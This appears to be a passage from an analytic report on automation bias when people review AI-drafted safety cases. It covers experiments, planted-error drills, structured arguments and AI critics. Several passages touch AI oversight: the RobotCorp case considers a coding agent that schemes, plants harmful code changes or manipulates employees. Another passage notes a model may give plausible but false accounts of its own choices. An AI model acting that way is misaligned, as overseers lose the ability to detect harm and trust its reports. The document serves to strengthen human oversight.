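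Judging first seems to have protected the radiologists from bad advice but also to have made them reject some good advice. For the findings with the most reliable correct answers, those who judged first were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group, and 94% accurate when it was right, compared with 96%. These differences are within the margin of error. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, and so was the average time, at about 190 seconds per image.

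Judging first can also make people stubborn. When the radiologists who judged first disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of their diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than they were. A reviewer who has listed nine hazards may likewise dismiss a tenth hazard in the draft, even though it is real.

A trial with doctors gave a less favourable result for judging first. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through difficult cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's answers. The doctors who consulted the AI from the start did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

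GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the doctors it was helping, so they were usually right to follow it. Nobody has shown that a language model chooses the limit for a hacking test better than an experienced reviewer does. If it doesn't, the reviewer has less to gain from reading the model's choice first.

The trial also showed that a model can anchor on a person's answers. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. A reviewer who wants an AI tool to find gaps in her list should therefore get the tool's list before showing it hers. In the human-first method that Siddique describes, the tool receives the reviewer's list first, although his formula allows for some loss from anchoring.

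Written expectations are of little use if the reviewer copies last year's, and even less if she asks a language model to write them, because the model may well omit the same hazards as the draft.

### Steps that delay or interrupt acceptance

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a person who is making a decision and makes them think before accepting an answer. Examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine, and requiring people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion.

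*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing steps with ordinary AI advice. The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or give their own answer first.

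When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time if they had a forcing step. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so the forcing steps recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing steps made no significant difference to performance.

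The experiment found no significant difference between the three steps. People who gave their own answer first, as a reviewer does when she writes down her expectations, did not do detectably better than people who waited 30 seconds. The groups may have been too small for the experiment to detect a difference.

Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An organisation that picks the review software its reviewers prefer could therefore choose the version that lets the most errors through. When the AI was wrong on the full task, the forcing steps raised correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the others, correct answers rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. If safety reviewers mostly belong to the first group, forcing steps might help them more than they helped the average participant.

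Interrupting a reviewer with a question can be more useful than delaying her if the question directs her to the right part of the draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. The tasks included summarising a news article and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group had to choose a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

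The assumptions question resembles asking a reviewer to find an embedded judgment. People who answered it accepted the fewest faulty plans, but the difference was statistically significant only when compared with the "what if" question, not with no question. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful, another sign that users' opinions are a poor guide to what works.

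In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question instead more than halves the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. The same analysis shows people doing better on plans with errors than on sound ones, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. The researchers may have reversed the coding of the outcome, in which case the analysis would favour the assumptions question. Until they clarify this, the study is weak evidence for or against the assumptions question.

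Participants could enter their own assumptions or choose from suggestions written by GPT-4o. A reviewer who chooses a suggestion lets the AI decide which assumptions to question. Having reviewers write their own assumptions without suggestions takes longer but avoids this.

Compulsory review steps can also make people reject good output. In an experiment reported in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), showing people an AI's intermediate steps made them rely on it too much. Requiring them to work through the decision step by step reduced this over-reliance but made them reject more correct advice. Participants who more explicitly considered the intermediate steps made better use of correct advice. A reviewer who clicks through ten compulsory questions without thinking could therefore reject a good draft without getting better at spotting errors.

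### Personal accountability

A reviewer who expects to defend her verdict has a reason to look at the evidence herself. Stein describes a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors. Making them follow a procedure did not protect them as much. A required signature will therefore do little if the reviewer sees it as proof that she completed the form.

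A second signature may do little to reduce errors, since the two-person crews in Skitka's flight experiment made as many errors as people working alone. For nuclear regulators, Stein recommends that the person who approves an AI-generated finding be clearly responsible for its correctness, and that this responsibility not pass to the team, the procedure or the tool's good record. The sign-off should show who exercised independent judgment and on what basis. In a safety case, one named person might be responsible for the scope and another for the limits.

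What reviewers are held accountable for matters as much as whether they are held accountable at all. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they relied on them. The effect was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that workers in the comparison group had accepted. Judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the draft may therefore produce more objections without making them any better at telling sound claims from flawed ones.

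Holding reviewers accountable for the quality of their reasons is safer. An auditor could pick a judgment that the reviewer accepted, such as the 20% limit, and ask her why she accepted it. The auditor should question accepted and challenged judgments alike, so that accepting the draft is not the easier choice. Stein adds that formal rules won't be enough if schedule pressure or the risk to their reputation deters reviewers from disagreeing. He would have reviewers record their doubts and the alternatives they considered.

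Accountability probably works better where mistakes come to light, and mistakes in safety review rarely do. Penalising reviewers only for missed flaws that later cause harm would also encourage them to challenge everything, because needless objections would carry no penalty.

### Planted errors and manual exercises

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still catch errors by planting some in the drafts they review. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, and argue that these should become standard practice in risk management. Stein recommends similar periodic blind tests for nuclear regulators, with a record of how many planted errors reviewers detect. He would also track how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations.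 If they detect fewer planted errors or change fewer recommendations, that could be an early sign of automation bias, though they would also make fewer changes if the drafts got better.

Planted errors also counter habituation, because any draft might contain one. The number per draft should vary and sometimes be zero, because a reviewer who expects exactly one may stop looking after finding it.

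The planted errors have to test the judgments that matter. Altered test scores would train reviewers to check scores. The organisation could delete a hazard from the list to test framing, or replace cautious wording in a conclusion with "demonstrates" to test sufficiency. Someone must record every change and restore the original before a decision-maker sees the case, so that the drill doesn't put a flaw into an approved safety case.

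Measuring a decline in detection takes more drills than one person can do. By the same calculation as for the trial, an organisation would need about 58 planted errors in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 45%. Twenty reviewers could cover this with three errors each per period, or slightly more because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. The organisation would learn about its reviewers as a group, but little about any one of them.

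Manual exercises address the slower loss of skill. Stein recommends that staff do selected review tasks without AI on a fixed schedule, and that the organisation keep the data, older analysis tools and written procedures needed for those tasks. If a developer uses AI to draft its cases, its engineers could write one section by hand each year, starting from the evidence. A newcomer could practise on an old case with known faults. These exercises take skilled people away from live reviews, and managers may cancel the exercises when work is busy. No experiment cited here has lasted long enough to show how much practice reviewers need.

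### Protected review time

All these practices take time, and drafting tools can reduce the time available. Siddique calls this compression a ratchet, in which managers tighten the schedule again because the lower quality isn't visible in the finished document.

Giving a reviewer more drafts has the same effect as shortening her deadlines. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for a case with 100 embedded judgments, or 24 minutes for each. If the developer submits three such cases in the same 40 hours, the reviewer has eight minutes for each judgment.

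Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, considers this problem in American government agencies, where officials have begun using language models to help write regulations. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues that an agency should limit its use of the models to what its staff can review. Applied to safety cases, this means a developer shouldn't generate more arguments than its reviewers can examine properly. Reviewers would need the authority to send work back unread, which a developer racing to release a model may be reluctant to give them.

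Siddique suggests using his formula to calculate the time below which AI-assisted analysis becomes worse than analysis by a person working alone. The idea is sensible, but the calculation depends on factors that nobody has measured. A developer could instead set the review period before anyone knows how quickly the draft will be ready, based on the number of judgments and the severity of the possible harms.

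Protected time doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since a reviewer can spend a month just checking references. It is valuable mainly because a hurried reviewer will skip the other practices first.

### Warnings, training and Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables human overseers to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard or override its output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, the article generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

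The article applies to AI systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The EU postponed these duties through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. A tool that drafts safety cases for a general-purpose model would probably belong to neither group, so the article is more useful here as an example of what lawmakers expect awareness to achieve.

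Awareness of bias has a poor record as a safeguard on its own. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still not notice when it is affecting her. Awareness did not protect Skitka's students, the pilots who received a false fire message or the writers who used a biased assistant. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did.

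According to Stein, exposing pilots to deliberate automation failures in training works better than warning them that failures are possible, although it doesn't eliminate the bias. He considers one-off awareness training insufficient and wants staff to learn where their tool is unreliable. A warning that the tool often copies limits from old templates is more useful than a warning that AI can make mistakes, because the reviewer knows what to check. This knowledge goes out of date when the developer changes models, so someone has to test each new version and update the training.

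### Which judgments deserve independent analysis

An organisation that asks reviewers to do their own analysis can still keep most of the time it saved by using AI to write the draft, provided they don't redo everything. Suppose a safety case takes 400 hours to write by hand and a drafting tool halves that. If three reviewers each spend a day writing down their own scope, harms, limits and evidence needs, they use 24 of the 200 hours saved. The extra time was also modest in the medical experiments. The doctors whom Everett and colleagues asked to answer first took about a minute longer than the usual ten and a half minutes per case, and the difference could be due to chance.

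However, when an outside regulator does the review, the developer keeps the hours it saves by drafting faster, while the regulator has to find the extra day for each reviewer. The regulator could reasonably ask the developer to pay for that time.

Ascher offers a test that can help decide how reviewers should spend their time. Under this test, agencies shouldn't use a language model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis. A lawyer can check that a regulation is consistent with one court decision, but checking that it is consistent with all relevant decisions means doing the research again. Safety cases likewise contain some claims that reviewers can check directly and others that they can check only by redoing the analysis.

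| Part of the draft | What checking involves | When the reviewer should do her own work |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, references, formatting | Comparing the draft with its sources | Not needed, a check afterwards is enough |
| Scope and list of harms | Searching for what is missing, which means doing the analysis again | Before opening the draft |
| Limits and pass marks | Asking for reasons, which the draft may not contain | Before seeing the proposed number |
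| Whether the evidence is enough | Deciding what a dangerous model's results would look like | Before seeing the results |

Read strictly, Ascher's test would rule out using AI to draft the list of harms. Under a looser reading, the model could propose a list if a person has made one separately.

Stein also wants to limit the extra work, so he would require independent assessment only for safety-significant findings, by a qualified person who has not yet seen the AI's output. But someone who picks out the significant findings from a draft can't pick a hazard that the draft omits. The scope and the list of harms therefore need independent work in every case, however routine the draft looks.

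The radiology experiment raises another doubt about reserving independent work for the most serious items. Fogliato and colleagues found that the order of review made almost no difference for critical findings. When the AI flagged one, 67% of the radiologists' diagnoses agreed with it if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they judged first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Perhaps the radiologists were already careful when an animal's life was at stake. If so, safety reviewers may need the most protection on judgments that look minor, such as a definition or a pass mark. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs further study and does not justify leaving serious findings unprotected.

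How the developer produced the draft should also affect where reviewers spend their time. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical when engineers reasoned through one and merely edited the other. He suggests that assessors ask three questions:

- How did people and the AI divide each part of the analysis?
- If the AI went first, is there evidence that it was good enough for that part?
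- Where did each safety claim come from?

A reviewer could use the answers to the first and third questions to find the parts that nobody has yet thought through independently. If engineers chose the limits but a model produced the list of harms, she should spend most of her time on the harms. The second question is harder to answer because Siddique's threshold for "good enough" comes from the same formula, which includes unmeasured factors. A developer could at least show how the model performed on older systems whose hazards are well known.

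The reviewer also has to trust the developer's answers, and engineers who edit a draft can mistake its ideas for their own. Saved prompts and earlier versions are better evidence than memory, but only if the developer decided before drafting began to keep them.

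## Making a draft's judgments visible and open to challenge

A reviewer can only question a judgment she notices. An organisation can help by changing the document so that each judgment appears as a separate item with a reason, a source and any known objections. Safety engineers already have notations for this. Researchers have also begun to test written statements of what a decision-maker understands, and AI models that search for objections.

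### Assumptions, justifications and defeaters in structured arguments

The Goal Structuring Notation has separate elements for information that is often easy to miss in prose. A context element records the setting in which a claim applies, an assumption records something the author takes as true without arguing for it, and a justification records the reason for a choice. In the invented cyber example, the context might be that the testers used the model without extra tools. The assumption might be that the 50 tasks resemble real attacks, and the justification would be the reason for the 20% limit.

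As Yu and colleagues explain, an author can also mark a claim with a hollow diamond to show that it still lacks support. An extension to the notation lets a reviewer draw a challenge to part of the argument and mark that part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. But these elements are optional, so an author who has no reason for the 20% limit can leave out the justification, and the diagram will look tidier.

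Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes this kind of omission harder. It requires a side-claim, or warrant, explaining why each step up to a higher claim is valid. In the cyber example, the warrant might be "a model that solves under 20% of these tasks cannot meaningfully help an attacker". Writing this out makes it clear that the claim needs evidence. Reviewers then examine whether the steps are valid and well supported, which defeaters threaten them, and how much doubt remains.

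Another notation, eliminative argumentation, builds the argument around doubts, called defeaters. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. One defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. The safety case's author gains confidence by answering defeaters, and any she can't answer stay in the case as residual risks.

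Writing out a warrant can change an argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, when they wrote a safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team started from Google DeepMind's scheming case, which assumed that oversight good enough for human employees would also be good enough for an AI.

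When the team wrote this assumption as a warrant, they saw that it contained no quantity and that no measurement could count against it. They kept it on record but replaced it with the claim that code review would stop at least a share *E* of planted harmful changes without raising too many false alarms. The new claim doesn't require reviewers to be better programmers than the AI, so four of the ten known objections to the oversight argument no longer applied. The team never gave *E* a value. This is a serious gap, but a reviewer of the argument can see it, whereas an unexplained value of 20% looks as if it has already been worked out.

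### A list of judgments for the cyber example

The judgments in a long safety case are spread over many pages or diagrams, and a table could gather them in one place. The table below illustrates this idea, which is not an established practice. In this hypothetical example, a language model drafted the cyber passage from an engineer's notes and last year's safety case.

| Choice | Who or what made it | An alternative | Does the conclusion survive? |
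|---|---|---|---|
| The case covers only cyberattacks | Last year's case | Add biological misuse, theft of the model and damage by mistake | Unknown, the case has no evidence on these |
| Testers used the model without tools | Test engineer | Connect the tools that customers will use | Unknown until someone runs the test |
| The limit is 20% | Last year's case, which gives no reason | Any limit of 16% or lower | No |
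| All tasks count equally | Language model | Fail the model if it solves any expert-level task | Unknown, it depends which eight it solved |
| The score has to be under the limit | Language model | The top of the 95% confidence interval has to be under the limit | No, the top is about 29% |
| Three testers are enough | Test engineer | Use enough testers to rule out a 10% success rate | No, that takes 29 testers who all fail |

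Three of the alternatives overturn the conclusion and three leave it unsettled. The model may still be safe, but the reviewer can see that the case for its safety depends on choices that nobody defended, two of which came from the language model.

The choices in the rows also interact. If the limit were 30%, the model would pass even if the comparison used the top of the confidence interval. Changing one choice at a time can therefore make a conclusion look weaker or stronger than it is.

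The RobotCorp case contains two similar records. One is a table of 18 defeaters that gives each defeater's status, its severity and the claim it attacks. The other is a planned register of everything the coding agent writes that feeds into the safety argument, such as tests and descriptions of its changes. The register will name an independent check for each item. Material from the agent does not count as evidence until somebody has confirmed it separately.

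The defeater table also shows that such a list can omit unsupported judgments. One entry covers the lack of a derivation for the case's main limit, a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000. But the team also split this allowance equally between harm with and without human malice, then split the share without malice equally between scheming and mistakes. They gave no reason for either equal split, and the table has no entry about them.

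The list also has no entry for the definition of unacceptable harm, which covers any death, more than one casualty, or losses above $10 million. A single non-fatal injury doesn't count, and somebody might well dispute that because the company's robots share a workspace with people. The case was unfinished and served mainly to try out a method, but people who were actively looking for hidden judgments still left some off their list.

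### The Understanding Basis

Writing a good safety case used to require someone to understand the system, so the document was evidence of that understanding. Barrett and colleagues argue that time pressure and AI-generated documents are making this inference unreliable. A company could now have a coherent safety case that none of its staff can defend.

Their remedy comes from a proposal by Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, that draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Elgin holds that someone who understands a subject is committed to a connected body of information, grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, and can use it to draw non-obvious conclusions. A decision-maker who knows only that a model scored 16% falls short of this. She comes closer if she can work out what would follow if the tasks had been easier than real attacks.

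Bloomfield proposes two documents. The Understanding Basis is an expanded safety case which argues that the available understanding is good enough for a particular decision. As Barrett and colleagues develop it, its author has to show four things:

- Internal coherence: the argument is valid, its parts agree, and it withstands the known defeaters.
- Tethering: the claims rest on evidence, and the author has shown where the evidence came from and why it deserves trust.
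- Felicitous falsehoods: any simplifications are true enough for the decision. Counting all 50 cyber tasks equally might be one, if the author can show that it doesn't hide a dangerous skill.
- External coherence: the case agrees with outside sources, or the author has explained why it differs.

Coherence can also be a warning sign. A case may be coherent only because its author left out awkward facts or glossed over the views of dissenting experts, which Barrett and colleagues call pathological coherence. They suggest asking whether the case becomes coherent only when the author narrows the boundary of the system. A reviewer can usefully ask this about a polished draft even when she finds nothing wrong with the text.

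The RobotCorp team recorded no pathological coherence in their safety case. But they left misuse and ordinary mistakes to separate safety cases that they didn't write, and they acknowledged elsewhere that leaving out misuse might be a failure in a real project. A reviewer could reasonably have recorded these exclusions as a narrowed boundary.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

The other document is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which the decision-maker argues that she understands enough to make the decision on the basis of the first document. She covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why she is considering this decision and not another. She includes the last topic because understanding the rest won't help her if she has answered the wrong question.

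For each subject she has to demonstrate five capabilities. The last column applies them to the cyber example.

| Capability | What the decision-maker should be able to do | A question she might face |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the claims follow from the evidence | Why do results on 50 tasks tell us about real attacks? |
| Explain | Put the argument in her own words | Can you explain the case to a colleague without notes? |
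| Predict | Work out how the case would change if something else did | What happens if customers let the model run code? |
| Challenge | Produce plausible defeaters | How could the model cause serious damage that the case ignores? |
| Revise | Work out what would repair the case | If the limit should be 10%, what has to change before release? |

No executive can reconstruct every part of a large safety case. When she relies on other people's understanding, she has to label this as "warranted deference" and explain why those people deserve her trust. An auditor can then distinguish what she understands from what she takes on trust, and examine both.

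She also keeps a register of what she does not understand. For each entry she records how well she understands it (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap alone if her decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise she has to close the gap, justify relying on somebody else, or not decide.

In the RobotCorp trial, one team member recorded in the register that they did not understand at all where the 1 in 10,000 limit came from, and that the decision depended on it. The method's rules blocked the decision until someone explained the limit or justified deferring to whoever chose it. The defeater table had rated the same missing derivation as only moderately severe. The register was stricter because it tied the missing reason to a decision that someone had to make.

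The register has two weaknesses. A person who doesn't understand something will have trouble judging whether it matters. She also can't list a gap she hasn't noticed, and she usually won't notice one that involves an embedded judgment.

Barrett and colleagues try to expose unnoticed gaps with tests that deliberately add friction. In one test, an expert prepares six changes to the system and keeps them secret until the session. The decision-maker then predicts in writing what each would do, and at least five predictions must be correct or well reasoned. In another, she has 90 minutes without AI help to find objections missing from the case, and passes if an expert judges at least two new and credible. She also has to find errors planted in an analysis, without knowing how many there are.

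### What the two trials tested

A team of four spent 12 weeks on the RobotCorp trial, with support from a research lead and Bloomfield. The work led the team to narrow its plan from deploying Gemini 2.5 for general use at the company to deploying a coding agent for product developers. The team then replaced the decision to deploy with a decision about whether to pay for more controls and evidence.

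Looking outside the case was especially productive. When the team compared it with the UK National Protective Security Authority's guidance on human insiders, they found they had not considered an AI that manipulates employees or helps an outsider reach the company's systems. The team also searched for felicitous falsehoods among four simplifications inherited from DeepMind's case and accepted none. Three became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

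The trial did not test other parts of the method. The team could not weigh the evidence for the new controls because nobody had gathered it, and the case was too immature for them to analyze the remaining doubt. They wrote 33 tests of understanding, but no one took them, so the trial can't show whether the tests distinguish someone who understands a safety case from someone who has only read it attentively.

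The tests also need work. Barrett and colleagues say they devised tests for every capability on every subject, but their list gives the test for revising the safety argument as "not yet developed". The decision-maker would grade five of the other tests herself. Each team member also took only one of the four subjects, so nobody had to show that they understood the whole.

According to Barrett and colleagues, writing the statements forced team members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had helped build the case. One member wrote that a good argument can make a reader feel she understands it before she does. This is encouraging, but the four were testing a method that one of their co-authors had devised, and they had no comparison group. A similar team might have found as many gaps in 12 weeks of ordinary review.

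For the second scenario, the team chose an argument with far more uncertainty and higher stakes. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current techniques would wipe out humanity, and propose a treaty to stop its development. The team sketched an Understanding Basis for this argument. They found that the same headings still applied, but much of the evidence was theory and analogy, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

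Time ran out before a Personal Understanding Statement could be written for the second scenario, so that trial tested whether the method's categories fit a very different argument, but not whether they help anyone understand it. Neither trial compared AI-drafted safety cases with ones written by people, so the concern that motivated the work remains untested.

### AI critics

A developer can also ask a language model to attack the argument. In one of the replication checks that Graydon and Lehman criticised, Gohar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. They gave it one claim at a time from two safety cases, one for the Large Hadron Collider and one for the drone's battery. Its objections at least partly matched more than 85% of the 123 defeaters that people had written.

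The 17 defeaters that the model missed entirely are more informative. Gohar and colleagues found that the model had trouble with defeaters that involved questioning an implicit assumption. One collider claim concerned a safety system that monitors a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not raise the issue. A critic with the same weakness might check whether a score is under 20% but not whether 20% is the right limit.

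The model also suggested five plausible defeaters that the drone's analysts had overlooked. One was interference that the drone would have to keep dodging, such as bird attacks, which do happen. So even a weak critic can help, and newer models may be better at challenging assumptions.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) evaluates a tool that generates defeaters for engineers to consider. Three reviewers assessed 171 of its suggestions, and eight practitioners used it while developing safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their cases and found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 5% of the suggestions were beyond repair, for example because they were incoherent.

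In Viger's user study, about 23% of the defeaters were found only by people and about 30% only by the model. If these are shares of everything found, both found the other 47%. If the people and the model also searched separately and their omissions were independent, both missed an estimated 23 × 30 / 47, or about 15 defeaters for every 100 found. If they tended to overlook the same things, the true number is higher, but the study's data can't be used to estimate how much higher because nobody found those defeaters.

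The four models in Yu and colleagues' test of automated review were better at checking form than at criticising substance. With detailed instructions, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four, scored 1.55 to 1.9 for the usefulness of its comments on form and 2.7 to 3 for its criticism of the argument, where 1 is best. The case for Baidu's self-driving software used the same test logs to support a claim about design and a claim about operation, and DeepSeek-R1 did produce one good question about whether the logs were sufficient for both.

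### Shared blind spots and silent critics

Like a second human reviewer, a critic adds little if it overlooks the same things as the drafter. If two models each miss 40% of the flaws in a set of safety cases, both miss 16% of the flaws when their misses are independent, and 28% when the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A drafter and a critic trained on much the same text could easily share a tendency to treat safety as a matter of biological and cyber risks.

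Yu and colleagues found that the four models agreed on their ratings about as often as chance would predict. This doesn't show that the models miss different hazards, because two models can give a case different grades while both overlook theft. An organisation could measure the overlap in what they miss directly, by deleting known hazards from old safety cases and recording which deletions each model detects.

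The RobotCorp case requires a measurement like this for the tools that check the agent's code, though the team had no data for it. It also does not count any tool the agent helped build as an independent check, because such a tool could miss the same errors as the agent. Under the same rule, a developer could not count the model that drafted a safety case as an independent critic of it.

Viger argues that a defeater tool carries little safety risk because if the model invents a problem, the engineer wastes some time but doesn't gain false confidence. That is true of the objections the model raises, but a reviewer can also gain false confidence when the model misses one. If the tool returns 20 thoughtful doubts and none mentions theft, she may conclude that theft has been dealt with or doesn't matter, and so make the kind of omission error the tool is meant to prevent.

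A critic's silence is some evidence that a draft omits no serious hazard, but a reviewer can't tell how much unless she knows the critic's detection rate. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of such an omission, and the critic catches 60% of these omissions and never reports a false one. If the critic raises nothing, the chance of an omission falls to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If the critic shares the drafter's blind spots and catches only 20% of omissions, the chance falls to only about 44%.

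A critic may often miss even obvious gaps. All four models that Yu and colleagues tested sometimes overlooked claims that the author had marked as unfinished. Those models are no longer current, but a developer should measure how often a newer critic misses gaps before being reassured when it reports none. The developer could also require the critic to list the hazards and assumptions it considered, so that the reviewer can see whether theft was among them.

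### When people use a model to check a model

Some researchers hope that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do if another model, or the same one, helps them check its work. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) tested a simple version of this idea with 106 freelancers. Each answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law or the invented language Lojban. For every question, they saw an answer from an early version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six questions, written by the same model, to guide their checking.

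The guiding questions did not help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each participant spent about 16 hours on research and would have been right about as often by accepting every answer.

Doing the research made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. Their explanations suggest this was because many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One participant researched each of the model's questions, saw that the findings agreed with the model's answer, and decided it was right.

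For each of the 12 wrong answers, an expert judged that at least one of the model's six questions would probably steer a layperson towards the truth. But on average only 39% of the questions would, and only 55% of those the model had labelled high priority. A list of assumptions written by a language model could likewise mix the important assumption with several that don't help the reviewer.

In debate, a better-known proposal, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Recchia and colleagues tried a minimal form of this in an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who could question the model were right 69% of the time. Those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was still below the model's own accuracy of 75%.

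This was a weak test of debate, because neither side could reply to the other. Recchia and colleagues cite studies in which fuller debates helped judges more than a single AI adviser did, but the adviser in those studies argued for the wrong answer half the time. An adviser that chooses its own answer and is usually right is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a method like debate than with a leading model's own advice.

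They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. Participants may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy raises the overall score without anyone catching the model's mistakes. However, harder questions could also explain the longer conversations.

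Safety reviewers know their subject better than these participants did, so they should be better at finding contrary evidence. But there may be no evidence against a disputable threshold, in which case failing to find any proves very little. Debate has a related limit. If two models debated whether 20% is too high, they would question the number, but nothing in that debate would prompt either to mention that the case leaves out theft.

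### When the model also writes the list of judgments

A hurried developer will probably ask the drafting model to list the judgments as well. The score was 16%, so the conclusion would hold under all three alternatives to the 20% limit if the model offered 18%, 25% and 30%, but under none of them if it offered 5%, 10% and 15%. Either list could pass for a careful check and contains no false statement, so a reviewer who accepts it also accepts the model's choice of alternatives, which is another embedded judgment.

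When the judgment is a number, the author can avoid this by recording the value at which the conclusion changes. In the cyber example, that value is 16% if the score must be under the limit, and about 29% if the top of the confidence interval must be. Nobody has to choose alternatives, and a reviewer can compare the values with the limit she wrote down before opening the draft. Framing has no equivalent value, so her own list of harms is still the best protection against an omission.

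The developer should use saved prompts, notes and earlier versions to fill in the column that records who made each choice, rather than rely on the model's account of its own draft. A model asked afterwards why it used 20% may give a plausible reason that played no part in the drafting. Where the saved material doesn't show who made a choice, the developer should write "unknown".

A reviewer can also test whether the list is complete. She picks a few pages of the safety case at random and marks every judgment she can find before looking at the list. If the list contains only six of the ten she marks, it probably omits many others, although with so small a sample the list's true coverage could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The test covers only judgments she can recognise in the text, so it won't reveal a hazard missing from both the text and the list.

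Personal Understanding Statements have the same vulnerability, since a decision-maker can ask a model to write the one-page explanation that should be in her own words. A live session in which she has to predict the effects of changes she has not seen, without AI help, is much harder to fake, so an organisation with time for only one of the tests should probably choose the live session.
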